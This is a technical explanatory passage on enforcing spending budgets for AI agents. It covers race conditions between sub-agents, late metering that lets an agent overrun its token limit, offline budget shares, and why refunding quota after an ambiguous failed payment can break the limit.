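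The meter must check the balance and subtract from it in one uninterrupted step. Otherwise, two agents can both read a balance of $1 before either subtracts it, and both spend it. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, collected 63 confirmed cases in which AI agents overran their budgets and found this kind of race between sub-agents in 11 incidents. In an experiment, a counter without protection exceeded its limit in all 30 runs, while a counter that only one agent could use at a time never did. Khan also wrote a software library in which a budget can move from one agent to another, but a program that tries to copy a budget does not compile.

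A meter can also stop an agent too late if it records the cost only after a call ends. In one of Ye and Tan's trials, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens (the units of text by which providers charge) used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it. Reserving the highest possible cost before each call prevents such overruns but ties up money. Khan's default method reserved four to six times the actual cost.

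Zhu and Wang prove that agents cut off from the meter can safely keep spending only if each already has its own share of the budget. Agents that rely on a shared meter would have to stop spending until the connection returns.

Returning quota after a failed call can also break the limit. Zhu and Wang give the example of a budget for two payments, divided between agents A and B. B makes its payment. A sends its payment request, but the reply gets lost, so after a timeout the system assumes the payment failed and gives A's allowance to B. B pays again, and then A's original payment goes through, making three payments on a budget for two. A longer timeout would not solve this, because a missing reply looks the same whether the payment failed or is only delayed. The system has to keep the allowance reserved until the payment service confirms that the payment did not happen and no longer can.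 Agenra avoids the problem by never returning the quota for a failed call, so each tool failure uses up one of the allowed calls.
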